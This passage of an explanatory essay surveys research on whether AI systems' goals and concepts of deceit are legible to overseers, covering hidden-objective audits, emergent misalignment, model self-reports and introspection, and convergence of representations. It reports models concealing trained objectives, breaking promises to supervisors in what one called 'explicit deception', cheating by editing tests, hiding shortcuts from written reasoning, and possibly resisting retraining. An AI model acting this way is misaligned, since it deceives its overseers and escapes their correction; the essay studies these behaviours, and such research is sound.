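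Before the researchers trained it to keep the secret, the model could also connect the objective to its own behavior. In one conversation it explained photosynthesis, gave a probability in two formats and recommended some documentaries. When the user asked why, it blamed biases in the reward models used in its training, though it denied following any explicit rule. After the concealment training, it answered the same question by saying it found the odds format helpful. The model now almost never confessed under automated questioning, and the two prompting methods that had worked for Marks and colleagues also failed.

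A sparse autoencoder found a feature that was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimal places or by encouraging people to vote, and also on the documents describing the biases. The model had apparently connected these habits with what it had read about reward models. But the same feature responded to chemistry and other technical topics in the original Llama, and Sheshadri and colleagues don't report switching it off to see whether the habits stopped. They also knew what they were looking for, and were unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't know about the biases.

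The model's objective was easy to state in English because the researchers had taught it in English. These audits therefore test whether people can find a goal that fits human concepts, and provide little evidence about whether a goal that arose on its own would also fit them.

### A bad character shared by many models

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Other researchers have produced it with harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports producing it with only 800 trivia questions with wrong answers.

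Soligo and colleagues then compared models that had become misaligned through different training data. In each model, they found the direction in the activations that separates misaligned replies from aligned ones. The directions were similar, and they could use one model's direction to suppress misalignment in another. Chen and colleagues developed a more general technique, *persona vectors*, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The technique starts from a plain-language description of a character trait and takes the difference between a model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. Steering with this difference strengthens or weakens the trait.

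In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether misaligned models also share the components that produce the behaviour. They trained three copies of the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy they ranked 368 attention heads, which carry information between parts of a text, by how far each pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in every copy. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. The table gives the share of misaligned replies.

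| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 replies to each, but the effect is large. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one misaligned copy into another, they recovered between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on which replies the model preferred. So something these models have in common helps drive their behavior.

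That something may be a type of character rather than a goal. Each copy starts out with everything the original model learned from human writing, which includes many villains, swindlers and people who give bad advice for fun. According to Anthropic's "persona selection model", a language model first learns to simulate many such characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. If the Assistant then writes insecure code for unsuspecting users, that is evidence about its character, and a character who does that would probably give dangerous medical advice too. OpenAI similarly traces the internal pattern behind emergent misalignment to training data that describes bad behaviour, and found that strengthening the pattern makes a model less aligned, while weakening it makes the model more aligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* calls the answers "stereotypically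 malicious" and identifies several such patterns, including one for a toxic persona.

On this account, the shared direction is a human stereotype. It might be a kind of natural abstraction, because it summarises which traits tend to go together in the characters people write about. A goal is different, because a system that has one will look for another way to reach a particular result when the usual way is blocked. Insecure code, racial stereotypes and hazardous medical advice don't obviously serve a common purpose, although a stock villain might produce all of them. Researchers could test for a goal by identifying a result the misaligned model seems to pursue, blocking the easiest route to it, and checking whether the model finds another.

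The agreement between these models is also weak evidence that different minds converge, because Haseeb and Tahir's three copies could have inherited the direction from the model they all came from. Comparing models from different developers would be more informative, though those models would also have learned about villains from mostly the same books and websites.

### Asking models about themselves

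If a model represents a disposition as its own, it should be able to report it. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) tested this by training models to behave in a certain way, without describing the behaviour to them, and then asking them about it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen et al., 2025) repeated three of the tests on open-weight models. A model trained to choose risky gambles always gave answers that fitted its training, such as "risk" when asked whether it preferred risk or safety. Models trained to write insecure code reported doing so in 82–85% of answers. The hardest test used a game in which the model manipulates a user into saying a secret word. When asked afterwards which word it wanted the user to say, the model gave a suitable answer 56–72% of the time.

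These success rates are high, but they may not require much of a self-model. Bozoukov and colleagues could reproduce nearly all of the effect by adding one fixed pattern to the activations. A pattern that favours risk would make a model both pick the risky gamble and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. That answer would be true, and training would have caused it, even if the model had used no description of itself. The patterns for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, with a cosine close to 0, and the pattern for one produced few correct self-reports about the other. So the experiment found no general faculty of self-knowledge. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) adds that such self-reports get worse when the behaviour appears only in response to a trigger. Overseers would most want reports about that kind of behaviour, such as the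 theft that happens only once the audit log is off.

Emergent misalignment offers a further test, because researchers can compare a model's harmfulness with its self-assessment. Vaugrante and colleagues compared the two in 15 versions of GPT-4.1, some misaligned and some then retrained on correct data, and found a rank correlation of 0.79. But the retraining changed the models' self-assessments more than their behavior. On scales from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the models trained on wrong trivia answers fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-assessed misalignment fell from 0.62 to 0.14.

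Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a sharper split. They trained six copies of a larger Qwen model on different kinds of bad data, then gave each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. The copies trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned system at least 96% of the time. The copies trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned system every time. Yet these three copies gave at least one harmful reply in ten tries to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. When shown one of its own harmful replies next to an alternative, the insecure-code copy picked its own as the more likely only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless replies.

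A preliminary look at the activations suggests why this can happen. Within each model, the direction for harmful behaviour was almost unrelated to the direction for calling itself misaligned, although both carried over between models. So what drives these models is largely separate from what they represent as their own goals. This also complicates the stereotype explanation, since a stock villain would presumably know it was one. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model that calls itself misaligned may just be saying what a malicious character would say, with no access to its own internals.

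Researchers had trained all of these dispositions into the models on purpose. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) instead studied the ordinary tendencies of 12 models, including how often each one lies under pressure or abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Blandfort and Pawar asked the models to predict how often they would do these things in different situations, and compared the predictions with what the models did. The average correlation was 0.04, so the predictions were nearly useless. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking it about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28. Other models' predictions about *themselves* matched its behaviour better still, at 0.35. The models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar did not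 detect better self-prediction in larger models.

The contrast with the earlier results makes sense if a trained-in disposition consistently influences everything a model writes, including what it writes about itself. An ordinary tendency shows up only as a rate across many situations, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single pass through the network contains such a rate. The tendency would then be represented only tacitly, and the model would have no explicit representation of it to use when describing itself.

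### Detecting an injected thought

Anthropic's experiments on introspection avoid some of these problems by changing a model's internal state directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of activations for a word such as "dust" and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" in this way and asked whether it detected one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials, and did so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

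Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to goals, because it concerns what the model meant to do. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated question, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the "bread" pattern before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model checks its earlier activations to decide whether an action was its own, rather than just playing a part. It also shows that the check is easy to fool, since the model claimed an intention that a researcher had planted.

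In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reproduced the main result in two open-weight models, a large Qwen model and a large Llama model, using 821 injected concepts. At the most favourable depth in the network, Qwen detected an injection 54% of the time and Llama 32%, but neither named the right concept in more than 14% of trials at any depth. When Qwen named a wrong one, it said "apple" three times out of four. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify what it is. Some of the apparent detection may also be a side effect of the injection, because at one setting Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

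*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) likewise traces noticing an injected thought and naming it to largely separate mechanisms. Before its training as an assistant, Google's Gemma 3 27B could not tell whether a thought had been injected, and claimed to detect one about 40% of the time either way. After that training, it detected 10.8% of moderate-strength injections and raised no false alarms. Removing the direction that makes the model refuse requests increased detection to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. Models may therefore be able to notice more than they normally report.

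Even if this ability were reliable, it might not reveal a goal. The models detect a disturbance that doesn't fit the conversation, but a goal that a model has had since training would be part of its normal state. An overseer would also need to know what the goal was, and models are worst at reporting the content of what they detect.

### An aim that nobody planted

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied an aim that nobody intended the model to have. In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever scores well. As with human raters, a model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever it thinks the grader rewards, and its behavior looks the same either way until the two conflict.

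Højmark and colleagues separated following the grader's preferences from following users' preferences by changing what the model believed those preferences were. They trained one copy on thousands of synthetic documents implying, for example, that OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. The documents never described how any AI system behaves, so the copies had nothing to imitate. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, it was putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

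The researchers applied this to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader increasingly often as training went on, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of the others against each other, how often the model sided with each changed comparatively little. This counts against the possibility that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

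Another experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if they said the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In one transcript that the researchers picked out, the late version reasoned about what the grader would accept, decided to make the promise and break it, and called this "explicit deception."

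Højmark and colleagues therefore have good evidence that beliefs about the grader came to drive the model's behavior. The model must also represent the grader in some form, or documents about the grader's preferences could not have had this effect. It is less clear whether the model represents pleasing the grader as its own goal. Some transcripts read that way, but the researchers deliberately used a measure that does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim.

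The method assumes that the model's concept of a grader is close enough to the one in the documents. Højmark and colleagues expect it to be, because they regard the user, the developer and the grader (which assigns the model's reward) as "natural abstractions" that any capable model has reason to represent. They take their results as some evidence for this, since plain-English descriptions changed the model's behavior in the predicted direction. They also warn that much more reinforcement learning could give models concepts that such documents can't express. The concept of a grader, like that of an overseer, is also an easier case than "what I want", which is more reflective.

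The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It correctly identified the models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership, but on three of four tests it wrongly showed a model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. It worked better on a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one set of comparisons, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the cheating one.

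All of this evidence comes from behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also describe a finding from inside a network, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5. As training went on, the model's activations increasingly distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat on from tasks that weren't. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. A representation that nobody had planted was therefore helping to drive the model's behaviour. But it was a representation of the grader, and a model can use its knowledge of a grader without making the grader's approval its goal.

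The exact aim of such a model is also uncertain. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least as plausible as reward-seeking. For instance, one model might aim for a high score on its current task, while another aims to have training preserve its present behaviour. Both would write code in the style the grader favours, and both would break the promise when they believed the grader rewarded it. Once training ended and there were no more scores to earn, the first would have nothing left to pursue, but the second might still try to stop its developers from retraining it.

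## Would a superhuman system still use a human-legible concept of deceit?

Højmark and colleagues could steer o3 with plain-English documents about its grader because the model's concept of a grader was close enough to the one in the documents. Overseers can rely on this match only while AI systems use concepts that people recognise. A system far more capable than any human might keep our concepts because they track real patterns, or it might replace them with better ones.

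### Do models grow more alike as they improve?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow larger and learn from more varied data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so networks trained on either should come to represent it in the same way.

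The activations of two networks aren't directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each network treats as similar, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images closest to it in a vision model's activations. They then found the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model's activations. The score is the average share of the ten images whose captions were also among the ten closest. It would be 1 if the models always picked the same neighbours, and about 0.01 if their choices were unrelated.

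Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but their agreement score reached only 0.16, or between one and two matches out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with each other and found more similarity among those that could do more tasks.

They suggest that this happens because few representations work well for many tasks at once. Larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world of separate events, where each event has exactly one image and one description. The proof concerns learners that distinguish observations found close together from pairs chosen at random. With ideal training, the similarity that such a learner assigns to observations a and b is,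 up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding the two together. Observations that occur together four times as often as chance would predict get a similarity of log 4. These frequencies are the same whether the learner sees the events or reads about them, so both kinds of learner arrive at the same similarities.

Deceit doesn't fit the assumption that each event has its own image, because a photograph of two people shaking hands on a deal looks the same whether or not one of them is lying. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. They expect models with different information to agree only as far as that information overlaps.

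In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study networks that learn by predicting the representation of one observation from that of another. They prove that such networks, trained separately on different kinds of data, learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if each training pair consists of two observations of one scene. Ordinary language models learn from parts of a single document. Balestriero and LeCun argue that these make poor pairs, and that this is why language models align with vision models only at large scale.

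### Coarse agreement, fine disagreement

Later studies disputed how much the models share. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, recalculated the scores and counted only similarity above the shuffled scores.

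The correction greatly weakened the trend for measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities. On CKA, one such measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while on the measure based on nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

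In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pool of candidates for the neighbour measure from 1,024 items to 15 million, and agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A small pool may contain only one other car, so both models choose it as a car's nearest neighbour. With more cars available, the vision model might choose one photographed in the same pose, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make. Agreement was stable when the number of neighbours grew with the pool. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

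Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree largely because some use stricter tests than others. Ten neighbours are about 1% of the smaller pool but less than a millionth of the larger one, so at least part of the fall in agreement comes from the stricter test. Strictness can't explain all of it, because pairs of models of the same type still agreed in Koepke and colleagues' larger pool. Shi and colleagues also found that correcting for the choice of the best pair of layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers, agreement on the overall pattern still rose with the size of the language model, so they consider global convergence an open question.

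*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. It compares the networks of shortest links that connect all the items in each model. But Shi and colleagues calculated that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this is mostly the same evidence of local convergence.

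Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend levelled off in recent language models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) recovered the trend by using clean, descriptive captions. Across 21 language models, agreement with a vision model correlated with scores on a test of general knowledge (0.66), but not significantly with scores on a test of mathematical reasoning. The best agreement between vision and language models was a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type.

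None of these studies covered deception. If the same pattern held for deceit, people and a very capable AI system would both treat a forged invoice as similar to a false alibi, but might differ on which half-truths are most alike. Overseers would then have more trouble with subtle cases than with blatant ones.

### Shared data or a shared world?

The models may be alike because they learned from the same human culture. People choose what to photograph and what to write about it, and developers collect much of this material from the same websites. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested this by controlling how much the models' training data overlapped. More overlap in either data or tasks made the models more similar. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that nobody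 has fully separated the effect of shared data from the effect of a shared world.

Similar designs could also make networks alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had an average similarity of 0.864 on the CKA measure, while trained ones had 0.612. An untrained network has learned no concepts, so a high score on this measure doesn't show that two networks share any. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that two systems can have the same structure without representing the same thing. For example, a table of distances between five towns could match a table of disagreements between five politicians.

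The best evidence that shared human culture doesn't fully explain why models' representations converge comes from scientific models. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, most of which don't learn from ordinary text or photographs. Some take the positions of atoms as input and others take strings of chemical symbols, but the models' representations became more alike as their performance improved. Physics constrains all of these models in the same way. It is less clear that anything constrains concepts of deceit as tightly, particularly where the boundary of deceit depends on human values.

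Learning from human culture teaches today's language models human concepts, whether or not other minds would find those concepts natural, and this helps overseers. Whether the models' concepts match ours because of human writing or because the concepts are natural matters more for a future system that learns mostly from its own experience. If human writing is the main reason, the match could weaken as that writing becomes a smaller part of the system's training data.

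### The case for alien concepts

Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to end in catastrophe includes the claim that an AI system doesn't think in our concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" ("Lethality 33"). He thought GPT-3's internal contents would probably make no sense to people even if they could see past the enormous arrays of numbers.

Wentworth quotes this passage in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* and describes what would follow if it were true. A faithful translation of a human concept might exist but be extremely long in the system's own terms. Developers training the system to follow that concept would need to hit a tiny target, and interpretability tools would find only rough correlates that fail in new situations. The system would also be clever enough to realise that its goals must eventually diverge from ours, so it would have a reason to hide them.

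Wentworth gives this picture only a 10–20% chance. He expects most human concepts to have reasonably short translations into a capable system's terms. He still doesn't think such systems would be safe by default, because he doubts that current training methods can reliably give a system the goals its developers intend. Yudkowsky shares this doubt, and guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed more about training than about concepts. Wentworth replied that they probably didn't differ much on training.

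*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives several reasons why a capable system might abandon human concepts. There may be many ways to divide up the world, and our choice may reflect human needs and brains. More useful concepts may exist that nobody has thought of yet. Or our picture of the world may be fundamentally wrong, in which case a system with a more accurate model will move away from it. But new concepts take computing power to develop and may take a lot of it to use. Classical mechanics, for example, is less accurate than quantum mechanics but accurate enough for aiming a cannon.

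As an extreme case, suppose an AI system predicts people by simulating the physics of their bodies and surroundings. Like Dennett's Martian, it could foresee that a manager will read a forged invoice and pay it, without having any concept of an invoice, a belief or a lie. It could also simulate the effects of thousands of documents and choose the one that leads to the largest payment. An overseer who searched its internals for an intention to deceive would find only representations of particles.

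Simulating the manager's brain atom by atom would take an impractical amount of computation. A human brain has roughly 10²⁶ atoms, and molecular simulations typically advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. With one calculation per atom per step, simulating one second of thought would take about 10⁴¹ calculations. The system also can't measure every atom to get a starting state, so it would have to construct possible brains that fit the available evidence, such as last month's emails. The efficient way to do that is to infer from the emails what the manager knows and expects, which is much like inferring what we call beliefs.

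The thought experiment therefore shows that accurate prediction doesn't logically require our concepts, but it doesn't realistically describe a superhuman system. A more plausible alien system would summarise people in an unfamiliar way. For example, it might describe an auditor by a few hundred numbers that predict which files the auditor will open and how long each will take to read. Those numbers would contain much of the information in our concept of belief, but no single number would correspond to it.

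### A curve that rises and then falls

Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, drew a conjectured curve of how easy models are to understand as they become more capable. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat more capable ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to form proper concepts and rely on confused ones. Models become easier to understand again as they approach human ability and learn the concepts people use, then harder as they pass that level and develop concepts people don't have.

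The curve is a guess about a general trend, and evidence from vision is mixed. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) found that as image classifiers became more accurate, they became less similar to human perception. It suggests this may be because recent classifiers had become better than people at the standard test, which would fit the falling part of the curve. But additional training could make a classifier more human-like without reducing its accuracy, so the fall in similarity wasn't inevitable.

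More recently, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) compared vision models with brain scans of people looking at the same images. Models that performed better were more similar both to each other and to the human visual cortex. The studies may be compatible, because a network could represent an image much as the brain does but rely on different parts of the image to name the object.

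The shape of the curve may also depend on the concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts little or no fall for everyday categories such as dogs, because once a system can reliably identify what people call dogs, it may have no better method than using the features people use. The essay predicts a steep fall for theoretical concepts, since physicists have repeatedly replaced their own. It also predicts new concepts wherever a system takes up an activity that people have never thought about, just as the inventors of chess needed the new concept of a pawn.

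To predict what people will call deceptive, a system has to learn the human category of deceit, just as it has to learn the human category of dogs to predict what people will call a dog. But a system that negotiates with thousands of other AI systems every second might invent concepts for moves that no human negotiator has ever made, and some of those moves might mislead people.

### What AlphaZero could teach grandmasters

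An unfamiliar concept may still be learnable. Someone from 1800 would find quantum mechanics bewildering, but a patient teacher could probably explain it. Researchers have tested whether people can learn the chess concepts used by AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became far stronger than any human by playing against itself.

AlphaZero was trained without human games or any reward for playing like a person, yet *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network. Many became detectable at about the time its opening play rapidly improved. This is good evidence for convergence because AlphaZero couldn't have learned the concepts from human games, although it and human players share the same board, rules and aim.

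Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack. They looked for directions in its activations that corresponded to particular plans, and kept those containing information missing from its representations of human games. They also required that another AI program could learn each concept from examples. Four grandmasters then solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

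| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the fourth's gain amounts to one more correct answer. The new puzzles may also have been easier, and no comparison group took both tests without seeing the solutions.

In one position, AlphaZero moved its bishop forward only to provoke a pawn move, and then retreated. The pawn's new position left Black's king weak enough for White to sacrifice a queen several moves later. One of the grandmasters had chosen a more natural bishop move, but called AlphaZero's idea "clever" after seeing the analysis. Each element of the plan was familiar to human players, but the combination was new, as was how readily AlphaZero broke rules of thumb such as never giving up a queen for lesser pieces.

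The teaching didn't always work. In puzzles about gaining space while a pawn down, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected its move in a different puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero give different weight to the same considerations. Human players learn early to bring the king to safety, while AlphaZero will sometimes leave it in the centre to gain space.

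Schut and colleagues chose concepts that an AI program could learn from examples and that showed up as simple directions in the activations, so their results don't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts humans can't understand. Chess is also an easier case because everyone can see the board and check a suggested plan by playing it out. An overseer can't do the same with a system's private predictions about its overseers. Unlike AlphaZero, a deceptive system would also have a reason to give its students misleading examples.

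### Learning about honesty early

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that the way developers train AI systems makes alien concepts less likely. His essay is partly a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to natural selection. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people ended up wanting other things, such as sweet food and friendship. Carlsmith points out that evolution could not make our ancestors care about genetic fitness as such, because nobody had the concept until recently. But language models learn what people mean by "honesty" while learning to predict text, before developers begin to shape their behaviour, so later training can build on the concept.

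Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand honesty without caring about it. He claims only that early understanding makes human concepts more likely to structure the system's motives. As further evidence, he notes that researchers often find recognisable concepts inside networks, though he adds that researchers are more likely to notice and report concepts they recognise. He also observes that the bad behaviour seen so far has mostly served goals that people can understand, such as finishing a task or avoiding shutdown.

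He still finds it plausible that the motives of current systems would look very strange if we understood them properly, and that this strangeness will persist or increase. Some transcripts of models' reasoning, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave him the impression of a "strange, alien mind". In his view, a system doesn't need perfectly human concepts to be safe. An image classifier can be reliable enough for practical use even if some doctored pictures fool it but wouldn't fool us. Similarly, a system's version of honesty would be good enough if it ruled out dangerous behaviour in every situation the system actually met.

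This comparison is less reassuring for deceit than for most other behaviour. A system pursuing some other goal may search for plans that its version of honesty fails to rule out, whereas a classifier doesn't search for pictures it will misclassify. Carlsmith acknowledges that strange motives would make behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to restrain systems smarter than people.

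A concept learned early may also change later in training. Ying and colleagues found that probes for factual truth were worse at detecting sycophantic lies in Llama after it was trained as a chat assistant than before. A superhuman system might go through far more training of this kind, much of it on problems whose solutions no person has written about.

### One human category, many machine ones

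A system trained on human writing will most likely keep the human concept of deceit for predicting people, but it may not use that concept to make its own plans. Similarly, a butcher with Jewish customers can use the concept "kosher" to serve them and ignore it when choosing his own dinner.

A superhuman system's plans might instead use finer categories than the human concept of deceit. Suppose a system writes reports for auditors and divides the deceptive ones into those the auditors will believe, those they will doubt but let pass, and those they will investigate. An overseer could reconstruct the human category by finding all three and combining them. A probe trained only on deceptive reports that the auditors believed might miss the other two kinds, but more varied training examples would help.

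The overseer has a harder problem if the system's categories group honest and deceptive reports together. Suppose the system sorts reports only by whether the auditors will close the file. An accurate report on a healthy company and a skilful forgery for a bankrupt one would both count as "file closed", and no combination of such categories would separate honest reports from deceptive ones. The system would still need to represent the company's finances to write either report, so the overseer could try to compare that representation with the report. The overseer would then infer deceit from other concepts, which must themselves be legible.

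People can also make a system less legible by accident, even if its concepts don't change. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Google reported that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but that the share the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. The model presumably still had the concept of a shortcut, since it kept taking them, but the concept appeared less often in the text overseers read.

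Training a system to have legible concepts carries a similar risk. If human concepts aren't natural for the system, the training may reward it for producing human-sounding explanations while it continues to use other concepts internally, whereas if they are natural, it may need only a little training to use them.

### Does a shared concept help or harm?

If a superhuman system shares our concept of deceit, developers can train it to be honest with a limited number of examples and expect it to generalise as they intend. Researchers can also look for the concept inside the network. But a deceptive system can use the same concept to predict which statements will arouse suspicion and which half-truths people will excuse.

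Researchers disagree about whether the natural abstraction hypothesis makes deception more or less likely. One writer argued that it could make deception more likely, because a system has to understand what its trainers want before it can pretend to want the same thing. A commenter argued the opposite, reasoning that if the intended goal is easy to learn, training is more likely to instil that goal instead of a crude substitute, and a system with the intended goal has no reason to deceive its trainers. Another commenter thought it was a mistake to expect shared concepts to produce honesty, because a system that is punished whenever people catch it cheating may learn that people dislike cheating without coming to dislike it itself.

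The disagreement is about how much a shared concept of deceit would change the chance that honesty training fails and the chance that a system deceives successfully if it does. Multiplying the two gives the chance of undetected deception. Nobody has measured these figures, but suppose for illustration that they are 50% and 40% without a shared concept, which gives 20%. If a shared concept lowers the first to 20% but raises the second to 70%, the result falls to 14%. If it lowers the first only to 40% and still raises the second to 70%, the result rises to 28%. Better detectors would lower the second figure, so the result also depends on whether a shared concept helps researchers find deceit as much as it helps systems hide it.

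Every language model trained on human writing learns about deceit from it, so much of the harm that teaching the concept could do has already happened. The trading model that misled Amy, for example, had learned how to give a manager a plausible explanation. Developers therefore add little risk by trying to get such a model to apply the concept to its own conduct.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that alien concepts would make it easier for a system to lie about its reasons and hide its thoughts from inspection. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested a possible benefit, that a system with no concept of "easy to understand" might be bad at persuading people to give it more freedom because its arguments would be too complicated to follow. But such a system could still learn by trial and error which messages persuade people.

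*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* also raises the possibility of limiting a system's concepts to fundamental physics, so that it can't easily model human psychology and use that knowledge to manipulate people. This might be practical for a system that designs materials and never needs to talk to anyone. But developers couldn't train such a system to be honest in the human sense, because it would have no concept of a listener's beliefs.
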